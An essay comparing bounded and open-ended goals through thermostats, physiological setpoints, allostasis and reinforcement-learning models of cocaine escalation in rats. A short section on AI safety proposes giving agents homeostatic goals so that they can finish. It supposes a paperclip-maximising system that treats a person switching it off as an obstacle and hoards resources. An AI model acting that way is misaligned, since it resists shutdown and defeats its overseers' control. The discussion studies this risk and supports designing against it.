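# Allostasis and drifting reference levels: when a bounded goal becomes open-ended

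## What separates a bounded goal from an open-ended one?

A bounded goal can be fully satisfied by some attainable level of a quantity, such as a room at 20°C, a full stomach or a hundred paperclips. An open-ended goal has no such level, so more is always better. The level at which an agent stops trying to change the quantity is the goal's reference level, which physiologists call a setpoint and psychologists and economists call an aspiration level. Reference levels can move, and sometimes they seem to rise after each gain, as when a person reaches the income they aimed for and then aims for a higher one. If that keeps happening, a goal that looks bounded on any given day may have no upper limit over a lifetime. When this happens is a question for physiology, psychology and economics, and lately also for research on AI safety, where some people want to build systems whose goals can be finished.

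A household thermostat is the simplest bounded case. Oxford University Press' *Thermoregulatory Control, Fever, and Behavioral Fever*, a 2016 textbook supplement, describes its parts. A sensor reads the air temperature, which is the controlled variable, meaning the quantity that the device measures and acts on. The dial setting, say 20°C, is the reference level. A controller compares the reading with the setting and switches the furnace or the air conditioner on or off. The gap between the two is the error, or "error signal" in Macmillan's textbook account, *Physiological systems are regulated to maintain homeostasis*. The furnace runs when the room is too cold, the air conditioner runs when it is too warm, and neither runs when the error is zero.

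This arrangement, in which an error drives an action that shrinks it, is called negative feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that all purposeful behaviour may require it, in torpedoes as well as in cats. They contrasted it with positive feedback, in which part of a system's output returns with the same sign as the original input and adds to it, as in some amplifiers.

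Now give the thermostat a second rule. Whenever the room reaches the target, the dial turns itself up by one degree.

Each time the room reaches the temperature set on the two-rule thermostat, the dial moves up a degree, from 20°C to 21°C, then to 22°C, and so on. At any moment, the device looks like an ordinary thermostat, with a finite target at which the furnace would switch off. But the room keeps warming until the furnace can no longer outpace the heat leaking through the walls, perhaps at 35°C. The furnace then burns continuously because the room never reaches the next target of 36°C. A heater with no dial, built to make the room as warm as possible, ends up doing the same thing. Is the two-rule thermostat's goal bounded?

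The trouble comes from the second loop, which is positive because a warmer room raises the dial and a higher dial warms the room. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, described a second loop that works differently, in what he called an ultrastable system. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces his definition, in which a slow outer feedback changes the settings of the fast inner one "when and only when" certain variables leave given limits. Ashby's outer loop therefore stops changing the settings once those variables are back within their limits, whereas the dial keeps rising as the thermostat succeeds in warming the room.

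A goal can stay bounded even when its setpoint moves, because a setpoint that moves doesn't always keep rising. In a fever, according to Oxford University Press, molecules called pyrogens raise the body's temperature setpoint. The patient shivers at a normal temperature until the body warms to the new level, and sweats when the setpoint later falls back.

A bounded goal needs a level of the controlled variable, x, at which the best possible score is reached. If r is the reference level, the score −(x − r)² reaches its maximum of zero when x equals r and falls on both sides. The score x has no maximum. Neither does log x, although its gains shrink, so that going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. Diminishing returns slow an agent down but don't give it a level at which to stop. A goal can be open-ended even if its score has a ceiling. For positive x, the score 1 − 1/x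 never exceeds 1, but a larger x always improves it.

### Reward as a shrinking gap

A thermostat's responses come from its wiring, but animals and many AI systems have to learn theirs. Reinforcement learning is the theory of how an agent can do so from rewards. Reward is a number that scores what has just happened. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from a situation or action onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, and the agent uses it to correct its estimates. If an agent expects 20 and receives 27, the prediction error is 7 and the estimate goes up. After enough repetitions, the agent expects 27 and the prediction error is zero, but the reward is still 27. A vanishing prediction error is therefore not a change in the reference level, though the two are easy to confuse.

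Standard reinforcement learning leaves the source of reward open: whoever builds the model picks the numbers. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive them from the body's needs instead. They describe an animal's internal state as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on (glucose, temperature, water), each with a setpoint h₁*, h₂*. The distance from the setpoints is the drive:

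D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how steeply drive grows with distance. The reward of an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so food is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to where it should be.

For a single variable, water, with n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the squared gap between the setpoint and the current level. If the setpoint is 10 and the current level is 4, the drive is 6² = 36.

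| Units drunk | New level | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 32 |
| 12 | 16 | 36 | 0 |
| 14 | 18 | 64 | −28 |

For an animal 6 units short of its optimum, reward peaks when it drinks exactly 6 units. Drinking 8 overshoots and earns less, and drinking 14 leaves the animal worse off than when it began. Keramati and Gutkin offer this inverted U as a testable prediction, in contrast to earlier models in which reward grows in proportion to the size of the outcome. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) restate in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that a nutrient that rewards a hungry animal carries a negative reward for one already at or past its optimum.

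An agent that collects as much of this reward as it can does not thereby become a glutton. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, provided later rewards count for less, maximising total reward is the same thing as minimising total deviation from the setpoint. The proof is short. Let each step into the future shrink a reward by a factor γ below 1. For any path that ends at the setpoint, the terms of the sum cancel in pairs and leave

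total reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total deviation

where the deviations shrink by the same factor. With γ = 0.9, the thirsty animal that drinks 3 units and then 3 more earns 27 + 0.9 × 9 = 35.1. The formula gives 36 − 0.1 × 9, which is also 35.1. Drinking all 6 at once earns 36, and no path earns more. However long the agent lives and however clever it becomes, the drive it started with caps its total reward.

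The same theory uses a fixed setpoint to explain behaviour that looks like the result of a moving one. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent also learns to warm up after the cue, though its setpoint never changes. Warming up early increases drive a little but prevents a larger increase later, so it has a higher value than doing nothing. Theorists of allostasis, the idea that the body regulates itself in anticipation of need, describe such cases with a setpoint that adjusts. Temperature readings alone would not show which description is right.

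A reward can also raise the stopping point without changing the setpoint. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus T to the reward of very tasty food, regardless of need. With a squared gap and portions of size K, they show that the bonus is equivalent to raising the setpoint by T/(2K). With T = 8 and K = 2, an agent with a setpoint of 10 behaves as though the setpoint were 12. It overeats because its target is too high, but it still stops, so its goal is bounded.

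All of this holds the setpoint fixed, as Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge. They suggest that a setpoint which adapts to experience could explain drug tolerance, and through it addiction and obesity, but they leave the matter to future work. Suppose the setpoint for water jumps from 10 to 12 just as the level reaches 10. Drinking two more units, which would have given the animal a reward of −4, now gives it a reward of 4. Another jump to 14 makes the next two units worth 4 again. If the jumps continue and the agent counts only these gains, the cap of 36 no longer applies. But each jump also raises the drive from 0 to 4, and if the agent counts that rise as a loss, the later gain at best cancels it, so the cap may still hold. The question of whether to count the rise doesn't come up when the setpoint is fixed.

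### Goals that an agent can finish

The stock example of danger in AI safety is a system designed to make as many paperclips as possible. No number of paperclips is enough, so more resources are always useful to it, and a person who tries to switch it off is an obstacle. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and Three Laws, 2025; the second name is a forum account) proposes instead giving an agent several goals, each with a target range, and penalising the squared gap on each one, whether the amount is too high or too low.

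An agent with a bounded goal of 100 paperclips makes about 100 and, if its other goals are also in range, sits idle. Squaring each goal's gap from its target keeps the agent from neglecting one goal for another, since a single gap of 2 gives a penalty of 4, while two gaps of 1 give a total penalty of 2. An idle agent also has little reason to resist a person who gives it new targets. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built test environments on this principle, using small simulated grid worlds in which some objectives are homeostatic.

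Such an agent may not stop even when its target stays fixed. Having 100 paperclips is different from being certain of having 100, so an agent could go on counting and guarding them to raise its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Pihlakas and Three Laws note that an AI under an excessively strong safety constraint might likewise use all its resources to verify that it is safe. They propose giving the checking diminishing returns too. That seems right, but it means the bound on paperclips is not enough by itself to make the agent stop.

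The dependence on the target itself is a more fundamental problem. In their scheme, people change the setpoints and the agent should accept the changes without causing them, though they list this among the open challenges and say the details still need to be worked out and tested. This does not cover the two-rule thermostat, whose target rose to 21°C because the device succeeded. Nobody chose that target, and the device did not manipulate anybody into choosing it. An agent built the same way makes its hundred paperclips and then has a goal of a hundred and one, which defeats the argument that it will stop.

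### Three senses of "bounded"

Pihlakas and Three Laws come close to this difficulty when they briefly remark that homeostatic goals are "bounded locally in time" but can be unbounded across time. Their example is the need for novelty, which a person can satisfy today but which returns tomorrow. They call such goals rate-limited. It helps to distinguish three claims that people can make by calling a goal "bounded".

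A goal is *bounded at each moment* if, at any given time, some attainable level of the controlled variable would satisfy it, even if that level changes later. A goal is *bounded in rate* if its reference level can rise by no more than a fixed amount per day, however capable the agent is. A goal is *bounded over the whole future* if a single finite level would always be enough, because the reference level never rises above it.

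| Goal | At each moment | In rate | Over the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the room at 20°C | yes | yes | yes |
| Raise the dial after each success by 1°, then ½°, then ¼°, and so on | yes | yes | yes, never above 22°C |
| Raise the dial by 1° after a success, at most once a day | yes | yes | no |
| Raise the dial by 1° after every success | yes | no | no |
| Make the room as warm as possible | no | no | no |

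The fourth row is the original puzzle. The temperature may climb slowly in practice, but only because the furnace is weak, and a furnace ten times as strong would raise it faster. A rate limit has to be part of the goal, because one that comes only from the equipment disappears when the equipment improves.

Which row a goal belongs in also depends on what one takes the controlled variable to be. If it is the amount of novelty in a day, a person's need for novelty may have the same reference level all their life, which puts the goal in the first row. If it is the total number of new things seen so far, the reference level rises each day by that day's worth of novelty, and the goal belongs in the third row. Similarly, a thermostat can hold one temperature forever, but the total fuel burned to do so grows without limit. AI safety researchers' concern is often with this kind of resource use,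 because an agent with a perfectly steady target can still need endless resources if holding the target uses them up.

The three kinds of bound have different benefits in an AI system. If the system's goal is bounded at each moment, it may at times have nothing to gain by acting, though these pauses can be very short with a self-raising target. A bound on how fast the target rises gives the people in charge time to notice and intervene. Only a bound over the whole future lets anyone say in advance how high the target will ever go, and the hundred-paperclip agent needs that bound to finish for good.

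## Do the body's setpoints move?

The simulated animals in Keramati and Gutkin's model keep the same setpoints all their lives, but a real body holds its temperature, blood pressure and fat stores at different levels at different times. Physiologists have argued for decades over how to describe this. Walter Cannon coined the standard term, homeostasis, in the 1920s for the processes that keep conditions inside the body stable. *Allostasis* (Sterling and Eyer, 1988) proposed replacing it with "allostasis", meaning "stability through change". On this view, a healthy body keeps changing its internal conditions to suit what it is about to need.

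The idea grew out of a puzzle about disease, which Peter Sterling recounts in his chapter of Schulkin's *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (2004). While canvassing door to door in Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland in the mid-1960s, he kept meeting people partly paralysed by strokes. Joseph Eyer, a fellow biologist, had evidence that stroke and high blood pressure are associated with unemployment, migration, divorce and other social disruption. A narrowed kidney artery can raise blood pressure, but in essential hypertension doctors find no such defect. Sterling argues that the brain keeps blood pressure high because it keeps predicting that high pressure will be needed.

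### Acting before the error

A thermostat does nothing until the room is too cold, and Sterling thinks a body that worked this way would waste too much. At rest, a person's muscles receive about 1.2 litres of blood a minute, a fifth of what the heart pumps. At full effort they receive about 22 litres, nine-tenths of a much larger output. The body can't keep a reserve to meet this demand, because it stores little oxygen and because spare blood would need spare lungs, heart and gut to support it. Instead it diverts blood from the kidneys and the gut, whose shares of the heart's output each fall from about 20 percent to about 1 percent. It can't divert blood from the brain, because a person faints within seconds if the brain's supply stops.

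Something has to set priorities among the organs, and Sterling argues that the brain does this best when it acts before a shortage. In a later paper, *Allostasis* (2012), he adds that this makes errors smaller and rarer, and that the brain can use the remaining errors to improve its predictions. An animal that moves somewhere warm before it cools saves the energy it would have spent warming up again.

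Insulin is the clearest case. The sight and smell of food trigger a pulse of insulin before any of the meal's glucose reaches the blood. In the usual account, the pancreas releases insulin in response to the rise in blood glucose after a meal, which brings glucose back to about 90 milligrams per decilitre. Ramsay and Woods (2016), in *Physiological Regulation*, report that the early pulse is small but greatly limits the later rise in blood glucose, and that people who don't produce it before a meal handle that meal somewhat as a diabetic would. The response is learned, and an odour can come to trigger it within two trials. If the odour then comes without the food, blood sugar can drop too low.

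None of this moves the setpoint for glucose. The body defends the same level but starts earlier, like the rats that warmed up before an expected dose of ethanol. By contrast, in the Harvard football players Cannon studied, anticipating a game raised the blood glucose level itself, so much that glucose spilled into their urine. Sterling counts both as allostasis, although only the second changes the level the body defends.

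### Blood pressure over a day and over years

A blood pressure reading gives the peak pressure at each heartbeat, then the lowest pressure between beats, in millimetres of mercury. Sterling's main evidence is a record of one man's blood pressure, measured every five minutes for 24 hours. His pressure stayed around 110/70 for two hours, fell to 80/50 when he dozed in a lecture and jumped to 150/70 when somebody jabbed him with a pin. It reached 170/90 during sex and fell to about 70/40 in sleep, with one hour as low as 55/30.

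Sterling sees no sign of a setpoint in these blood pressure readings. The pressure spent about as long far below its usual level as above it, whereas a setpoint with occasional bursts of arousal would produce mainly rises. The pressure also did not lag or oscillate the way it would under a badly tuned controller. He argues that 110/70 is the most common reading because it suits the most common level of demand.

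But one man's pressure trace can't show whether the setpoint moves, because a fixed setpoint that the brain overrides when it needs to would give much the same trace. To tell the two apart, we have to look at what resists the changes in pressure, which from minute to minute is the baroreflex. It relies on baroreceptors, stretch sensors in the walls of the aorta and of the carotid arteries in the neck. When pressure rises, they fire faster, and the reflex slows the heart and relaxes the blood vessels. When pressure falls, the reflex does the opposite.

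Physiologists generally believed until 1980 that exercise overrode the baroreflex or switched it off, according to *Resetting of the Baroreflex Control of Sympathetic Vasomotor Activity during Natural Behaviors*. The review argues that exercise and stress reset the reflex instead. Some of the evidence, summarised in *Cardiovascular Reflexes*, comes from people exercising in a collar that varies the pressure on the neck. Their reflex responded to the collar as strongly as at rest, but around a higher blood pressure. So the reference level does seem to move, at least in exercise.

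Blood pressure comes back down after exercise, but on a high-salt diet it may stay high for years. *Silent Effects of High Salt* describes how the baroreceptors then adapt, so that a pressure that once registered as high comes to register as normal. In experiments cited in *Linear and nonlinear identification of the carotid sinus baroreflex*, 20 minutes at a new pressure was enough to start this resetting. One possible cause is that tissue attached to the nerve endings slowly lengthens, which reduces the strain on them. The brain contributes too, since a steady pressure on the baroreceptors on one side of the neck can reset the reflex on the other side.

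This is useful for sensors in general. Sterling notes that a visual sensor has a useful range of only about tenfold, while light changes ten-billion-fold between day and night. The sensor has to keep shifting its range to match the light. A baroreceptor that does the same with pressure is *tracking*, meaning that its reference level moves toward the level it has recently sensed.

Suppose the reflex centres on an average pressure of 100 and salt pushes the pressure up to 120. At first the reflex works against the extra 20, but it stops once it has centred on 120. It doesn't then push the pressure on to 140, and if the pressure fell back to 100, the reflex would at first resist the fall. Resetting therefore removes a brake on rising pressure but supplies no upward push, which has to come from something else, in this case the salt.

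It isn't clear how much that brake matters over the long run. When experimenters cut the baroreceptor nerves in animals, pressure rises for only a few days. *Neural set point for the control of arterial pressure* recounts that Guyton and his colleagues took this as evidence that the long-term level depends on how much salt and water the body excretes, and not on the nervous system. Later work on the nerves that supply the kidneys has made that distinction less clear. *Arterial Baroreceptor Reflex Counteracts Long-Term Blood Pressure Increase in the Rat Model* disputes the inference because a reflex can matter in the long run even if removing it has only a brief effect. If Guyton was right, the resetting of the reflex is more a consequence of lasting high pressure than a cause of it.

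### Early action, shifted setpoints, lasting resets and settling

Fever shows more plainly how to recognise a setpoint that has moved. In 1965 the physiologist H. T. Hammel wrote the body's thermostat as an equation, which Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, reproduce. In slightly simpler notation it is

R − R₀ = α(T − T_set)

where R is the body's heat production, R₀ is its resting value, T is the body's temperature and T_set is the setpoint. The constant α is negative, because a body below its setpoint makes more heat. Take two people who are both at 38.5°C. One is in a sauna with a setpoint of 37°C, so T − T_set is +1.5, and he sweats and looks for the door. The other has flu and a setpoint of 39.5°C, so T − T_set is −1, and he shivers and asks for another blanket. Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological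 Regulation*, use C. J. Gordon's terms for the two cases. The sauna causes a "forced" change, which the body's responses oppose, and the infection causes a "regulated" one, which they help along.

Nicholas Mrosovsky, who studied hibernation, called changes in the level that the body defends *rheostasis*. Some of these changes are reactive, such as fever, which ends with the infection. Others are programmed, as in hibernation. A hibernating mammal still regulates its temperature, but at a much lower setpoint. From time to time it raises the setpoint and warms up, which lets it clear wastes such as urea. Mrosovsky regarded these changes as an elaboration of homeostasis. Sterling dislikes even the idea of a shifting setpoint, and says that temperature in a fever responds to specific signals that rise and fall.

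Many physiologists now doubt that there is any setpoint to shift. Ramsay and Woods cite a 1973 experiment in which Carlisle and Ingram moved the temperatures of the spinal cord and the hypothalamus (a control region at the base of the brain) in opposite directions, and warming and cooling responses ran at the same time. A single controller that compared one temperature with one setpoint would not trigger both. Each response seems to have its own sensor and threshold, and body temperature settles where their effects balance. Similarly, a house with a heater that starts below 18°C and a fan that starts above 22°C will stay near 20°C, even though neither device is set to 20°C.

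The explanation for stable body weight may be even simpler. Suppose a man eats 2,400 kilocalories a day whatever he weighs, and burns 30 per kilogram of body weight. Below 80 kilograms he gains weight and above 80 he loses it, so he settles at 80. If richer food takes him to 2,700 kilocalories a day, he settles at 90. He has no target of 80 or 90, and researchers who explain body weight this way call the result a *settling point*. This account can't be quite right if fatness affects how much people eat, as it seems to. Rats in George Collier's experiments changed the number, size and timing of their meals to suit whatever obstacles he put between them and their food, and still kept a stable weight. But that doesn't prove there is a single setpoint, because several separate feedback loops could produce the same stability.

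| What happens | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early action | Insulin before a meal | The timing of the response, with the same setpoint |
| Rheostasis | Hibernation, fever | The setpoint, for a season or an illness |
| Lasting reset | The baroreflex under years of high pressure | The reference level, which follows the load |
| Settling | Body weight on a richer diet | Intake or expenditure, with no setpoint |

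In this example, the man's body has no setpoint for weight, and he goes from 80 to 90 kilograms because of a change in his food. Somebody who saw only the weight gain might conclude that his setpoint had risen.

### Is allostasis only a new name?

Day (2005), in *Defining stress as a prelude to mapping its neurocircuitry*, argues that allostasis rests on misunderstandings of homeostasis, and that the original concept, read accurately, already covers whatever is true in allostasis. The history partly supports him. Cannon chose the prefix *homeo-*, meaning similar, over *homo-*, meaning same, because he expected some variation. Hammel was modelling adjustable setpoints about 25 years before Sterling and Eyer complained that homeostasis didn't allow for them. But Cannon's descriptions of homeostasis left out learning and anticipation. Ramsay and Woods think the concept can easily include both,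 since acting in anticipation makes the same correction earlier.

Bechtel and Bich attribute the insistence on fixed setpoints to the cyberneticists rather than to Cannon. After Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tied purpose to negative feedback, physiologists adopted the engineers' vocabulary, and by 1982 a leading textbook defined homeostasis as the maintenance of "static, or constant" conditions. On this reading, Sterling's criticisms apply to the textbook definition but not to Cannon's broader idea, which can accommodate rheostasis, allostasis and related concepts. In *Homeostasis and Health*, Bich and Menatti (2025) apply the argument to medicine. They argue that doctors who picture health as a return to a setpoint may overlook other kinds of regulation or choose treatments that make matters worse, and one of their examples is the management of fever. They propose defining health by the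 capacity to change, which is close to Sterling's view, although they keep Cannon's term "homeostasis".

The meaning of allostasis has also changed. McEwen and Stellar's *Stress and the individual* (1993) introduced "allostatic load" for the wear on the body from repeated or prolonged stress responses, and many researchers now use allostasis for regulation that has gone wrong. Ramsay and Woods want to keep the term for cases in which opposing responses run at once or a correction overshoots and persists, as in a flat where the furnace and the air conditioner are both on. Armadillos at −5°C, for instance, shivered until their body temperature was up to 3°C higher than in comfortable surroundings. This gives a clearer test for when the word applies, but it nearly reverses Sterling's meaning, because he proposed allostasis as the efficient way to run a body.

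Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Both sides accept that the level a body defends can change, but they disagree about what, if anything, stores it. If a reference level is the point where the body stops pushing, it doesn't have to be stored anywhere. Ramsay and Woods describe a "null zone" in which all the responses are at their minimum, and that zone is enough to define a reference level in this sense.

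### Up, down or without limit

Allostatic theory doesn't imply that defended levels keep climbing. Blood pressure falls in sleep, a hibernating animal lowers its temperature, and a fever ends. If the level follows the predicted need, as Sterling holds, it falls as readily as it rises and stays bounded as long as the need does.

Some increases persist after their cause is gone. Ramsay and Woods describe rats given several doses of furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys lose sodium. The rats ate more salt to make up the loss, but many kept eating too much of it for the rest of their lives, even after the losses had stopped. This is a ratchet in salt intake, though the finding doesn't show an appetite that grows each year.

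A level keeps rising only if each rise increases the need. Sterling gives examples in *Predictive regulation and human design*. Arteries under high pressure thicken and stiffen, so the body needs more pressure to move the same blood, and the extra pressure stiffens them further. Tissues exposed to a lot of insulin become less sensitive to it, so the body needs more. Sterling argues that consumption follows the same pattern because people learn from rewards that are better than expected. Where modern life offers few kinds of pleasant surprise, he says, people need larger amounts of the same rewards, and each larger amount raises what they expect next. Koob and Le Moal's theory of addiction describes a similar spiral.

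Sterling presents all of these as pathologies of modern conditions, and says that wild animals tend not to overeat or to forage more than they need. His claim about consumption is the least secure. One reviewer of the submitted draft objected that he had only examples and anecdotes as evidence that modern life offers less variety, and suggested that a scientist in San Francisco encounters more variety than a hunter-gatherer did.

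The arteries are a more likely example of the two-rule thermostat, but a loop in which each rise requires another can still level off, as the thermostat's dial does when each step is half the one before. If each rise in pressure instead requires another just as large, the pressure climbs until something in the body fails. Sterling doesn't estimate the size of the steps, so we can't tell from his account which happens in hypertension.

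## Can a setpoint climb through use?

Researchers have measured a possible spiral of this kind in rats that can give themselves cocaine. When a rat presses a lever, a catheter delivers a small dose into its vein over a few seconds, and then the lever does nothing for 20 seconds. Otherwise the rat can press as often as it likes during the session, so its intake shows roughly how much is enough for it.

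In 1998 and 1999, Serge Ahmed and George Koob published the experiments that most later work follows. Some of their rats had access to a cocaine lever for one hour a day and others for six. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, recount that the one-hour rats took a low and stable amount, while the six-hour rats increased their intake from day to day until it was 200 percent greater than that of the one-hour rats. When Ahmed and Koob cut the six-hour rats back to one hour a day, the rats' intake fell only gradually. It fell faster once they had the lever for just one hour a week.

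A rat with six hours of access will take more cocaine in total even if the rat itself hasn't changed. The fairer comparison is the first hour, when both groups have had the same opportunity. A later study, *Protracted Abstinence From Extended Cocaine Self-Administration Is Associated With Hypodopaminergic Activity*, found that first-hour intake also rose over the sessions in long-access rats and stayed flat in short-access rats. A few experiments with this design have found no escalation, though Keramati and colleagues judge them a small minority. Ahmed co-wrote their paper, so its account of his work is not independent.

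The rats seem to hold something at a steady level. They press in a quick burst at the start of a session, which researchers call loading, and then settle into regular intervals. If each press delivers a larger dose, they press less often, so their hourly intake hardly changes. After escalation, the six-hour rats still show this pattern, but they take more per hour than the one-hour rats at every dose tested.

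Ahmed and Koob explained this by a change in the "hedonic set point", roughly the level of reward at which the animal stops seeking more. Koob and Michel Le Moal had proposed the underlying theory in 1997. On their account, repeated use weakens the drug's pleasant effects and activates the brain's stress systems, which shifts the setpoint. The animal then takes more of the drug to get back to a level it used to reach with less, or with none.

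### A setpoint that rises with each dose

In Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 theory, an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to a fixed setpoint. In the 2017 model, the setpoint can move. Cocaine raises an internal variable, h, which then falls as the body clears the drug. At the start of a session, h is 0, and the setpoint, h\*, is 100 in a rat that has never had cocaine. The first few doses close much of that gap, so they are very rewarding, and the simulated rat presses as fast as the lever allows. Once h is near 100, another dose would overshoot the setpoint, so the rat waits until h has dropped far enough for a dose to be worth taking.

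Meanwhile each infusion also pushes the setpoint up a little, by an amount that depends on the dose. Time without cocaine slowly brings it down again. Keramati and colleagues describe this rule in words in their main text, and add a lower and an upper limit, which are 100 and 200 in their simulations. The simplest equations that fit the description are

after an infusion of dose K: h\* becomes h\* + aK, but never more than 200

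after an hour without cocaine: h\* becomes h\* − b, but never less than 100

where the constants a and b set how fast the setpoint rises and recovers.

This forms a positive feedback loop, as in the two-rule thermostat. The body clears a roughly constant share of the cocaine each minute, so a rat that keeps the drug at twice the level has to replace twice as much. A higher setpoint requires more infusions, and each infusion raises the setpoint further. But unlike the thermostat's dial, which moved only when the room reached its target, the rat's setpoint rises with every dose, whether or not the rat ever reaches the target.

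### Why one hour is safe and six are not

Suppose each infusion raises the setpoint by 0.1, a rat takes 14 infusions an hour, and each hour without cocaine lowers the setpoint by 0.2. These rates are illustrative and ignore the extra infusions a higher setpoint leads to.

| Access per day | Rise during the session | Room for recovery afterwards | Change over the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0, because the setpoint can't go below 100 |
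| 3 hours | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 8.4 | 3.6 | +4.8 |
| 12 hours | 16.8 | 2.4 | +14.4 |

With one hour of access, the setpoint is back at 100 long before the next session. With six hours, it starts each day 4.8 higher than the day before and reaches 200 in about three weeks. With twelve, it gets there in a week. If u is the rise per hour of access, the two effects cancel at a daily access time of

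T = 24b / (u + b)

which is 24 × 0.2 / 1.6, or 3 hours. Nothing in the rat changes abruptly at three hours. The threshold exists because the rise and the recovery compete for the same 24 hours, and the floor at 100 hides the competition as long as recovery is winning.

Keramati and colleagues also get a critical time of three hours in their simulation. That figure depends on their parameters, but an experiment supports the existence of a threshold. In 2007, Wee, Specio and Koob varied session length and found a minimum below which rats did not escalate. Above that minimum, longer sessions made them escalate faster.

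More oddly, the model predicts that a rat that has already escalated will keep taking cocaine at the higher rate if its access drops from six hours a day to three, because its setpoint should neither rise nor recover. A rat that has only ever had one hour a day should keep taking it at the lower rate when moved up to three. The two rats would then take different amounts for as long as they stayed on the same schedule.

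Whether the setpoint acts as a ratchet depends on the schedule. With three hours of access a day, it stays at whatever level it has reached, but with one hour a day it slowly falls. In the simulation, it had not fully recovered after five weeks of limited access following escalation.

### What the ceiling does

The simulated rat's goal is bounded over the whole future only because the model limits the setpoint to 200. A rat that held h at 200 would always have enough. Without the limit, the setpoint of the six-hour rat in the table would rise by 4.8 a day for as long as the experiment lasted. The rat's goal would still be bounded at each moment, but no level of h would be enough permanently.

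Keramati and colleagues justify the limit on the grounds that biological variables can't be infinite. That's surely true of rats, but it makes the limit an assumption about the body, added to the rule for moving the setpoint. Nothing in the rule itself slows the climb as the setpoint gets higher. Recovery doesn't limit the setpoint either once daily access exceeds the critical time, because each day's rise is then larger than each day's recovery.

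Escalation in real rats does seem to level off, but a plateau in intake would be weak evidence that the setpoint has a ceiling. The lever's 20-second pause and the amount of drug a rat's body can tolerate both limit how fast the rat can take it. A rat whose setpoint kept rising beyond what it could safely reach might show the same plateau.

### Tests of the model

The dose experiments can distinguish a raised setpoint from ordinary tolerance, in which each milligram has less effect, but over most of the dose range the two look the same. Suppose a rat takes 4 milligrams an hour, as 16 infusions of 0.25 milligrams or 8 of 0.5. If tolerance halves the drug's effect, the rat needs 8 milligrams an hour, so it takes 32 of the smaller infusions or 16 of the larger. If its setpoint doubles instead, it takes the same number.

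Tolerance and a raised setpoint should produce different behaviour at very small doses. As the dose shrinks, pressing the lever eventually stops being worth the effort. A tolerant rat should give up sooner, because each dose affects it less, and its highest rate of pressing should be no higher than before. A rat with a raised setpoint is further from its target, so in the model even a small dose is worth more to it. It should keep pressing at doses that other rats ignore, and its highest rate should go up. The test uses only behaviour, so it could in principle work on an artificial agent too.

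Keramati and colleagues checked part of this in data from 17 rats that Ahmed and two other colleagues had published in 2007. Rats that started pressing at lower doses also had higher maximum rates, as the model predicts if their setpoints differ. That is fairly good evidence that setpoints vary between rats, but not that cocaine raised them, because the analysis compares different animals rather than the same animals before and after escalation. *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure*, a review, does say that escalation moves the whole dose curve upward in a way that can't be explained simply by a change in sensitivity to the drug.

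A second test examined how rats regulate their intake. Halfway through a two-hour session, the researchers cut the dose for 21 rats from 1 milligram to 0.125 milligrams without any signal. In earlier models, a rat presses as soon as the drug level falls below a threshold, so it would respond to the cut by pressing at a faster steady rate. In the 2017 model, the rat lets the level drop some way below the setpoint, takes what it expects to be a full dose, is still short and presses rapidly to catch up. The actual rats did press in a short burst before settling down, with the first two intervals shorter than the later ones. This supports the idea that rats regulate their intake around a setpoint, though a fixed setpoint would produce the same burst.

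The moving setpoint is more useful for explaining what happens after punishment. When each infusion came with an electric shock for one 45-minute session, both groups nearly stopped taking cocaine. After the shocks ended, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within one session, while the one-hour rats were still below theirs after three. In the model, a rat with a higher setpoint has a gap large enough to make an occasional press worth the expected shock. It therefore discovers that the shocks have ended, which many of the one-hour rats never do.

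In the model, a rat can also stop pressing while its setpoint stays high. In one experiment, the lever delivered nothing for ten days while the researchers gave the rats occasional injections of cocaine. The injections set off bouts of pressing that faded over this period. In the simulation, the pressing fades because the rat learns that the lever no longer works, and the setpoint is still well above 100 at the end. Keramati and colleagues predict that such a rat would return to its escalated intake within a single six-hour session if the lever worked again. A rat whose setpoint had recovered would have to escalate from the beginning.

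All of these tests rely on inferring the setpoint from how the rats take cocaine, and Keramati and colleagues admit that there is no other objective measure of how far a rat is from it. This matters most at the start, because a rat already at its setpoint would get no reward from its first dose. The model therefore has to assume that nearly all laboratory rats are below their setpoint before they ever try the drug. Keramati and colleagues suspect that barren cages cause this gap, and point to the Rat Park experiments, in which rats living together in a large, enriched colony drank much less morphine than rats living alone. That result is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that rats with other things to do spend less time on drugs.

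### A higher target or a duller response?

One line of evidence doesn't use drug intake as its measure. Ahmed, Kenny, Koob and Markou (2002) measured the minimum electric current in the brain that rats found rewarding. A higher threshold means that the reward system responds less. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* reports that the thresholds climbed from session to session in rats with six hours of access to cocaine a day, but not in rats with one hour or in controls. The thresholds rose after each session and had not come back down by the next, so they moved further from normal. The rise came before the escalation in intake and correlated strongly with it. *The dark side of emotion* mentions similar results for methamphetamine, heroin and nicotine.

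The timing makes it less likely that thresholds rose because the rats were already taking more. But long access could still have caused both changes separately, with the thresholds rising sooner.

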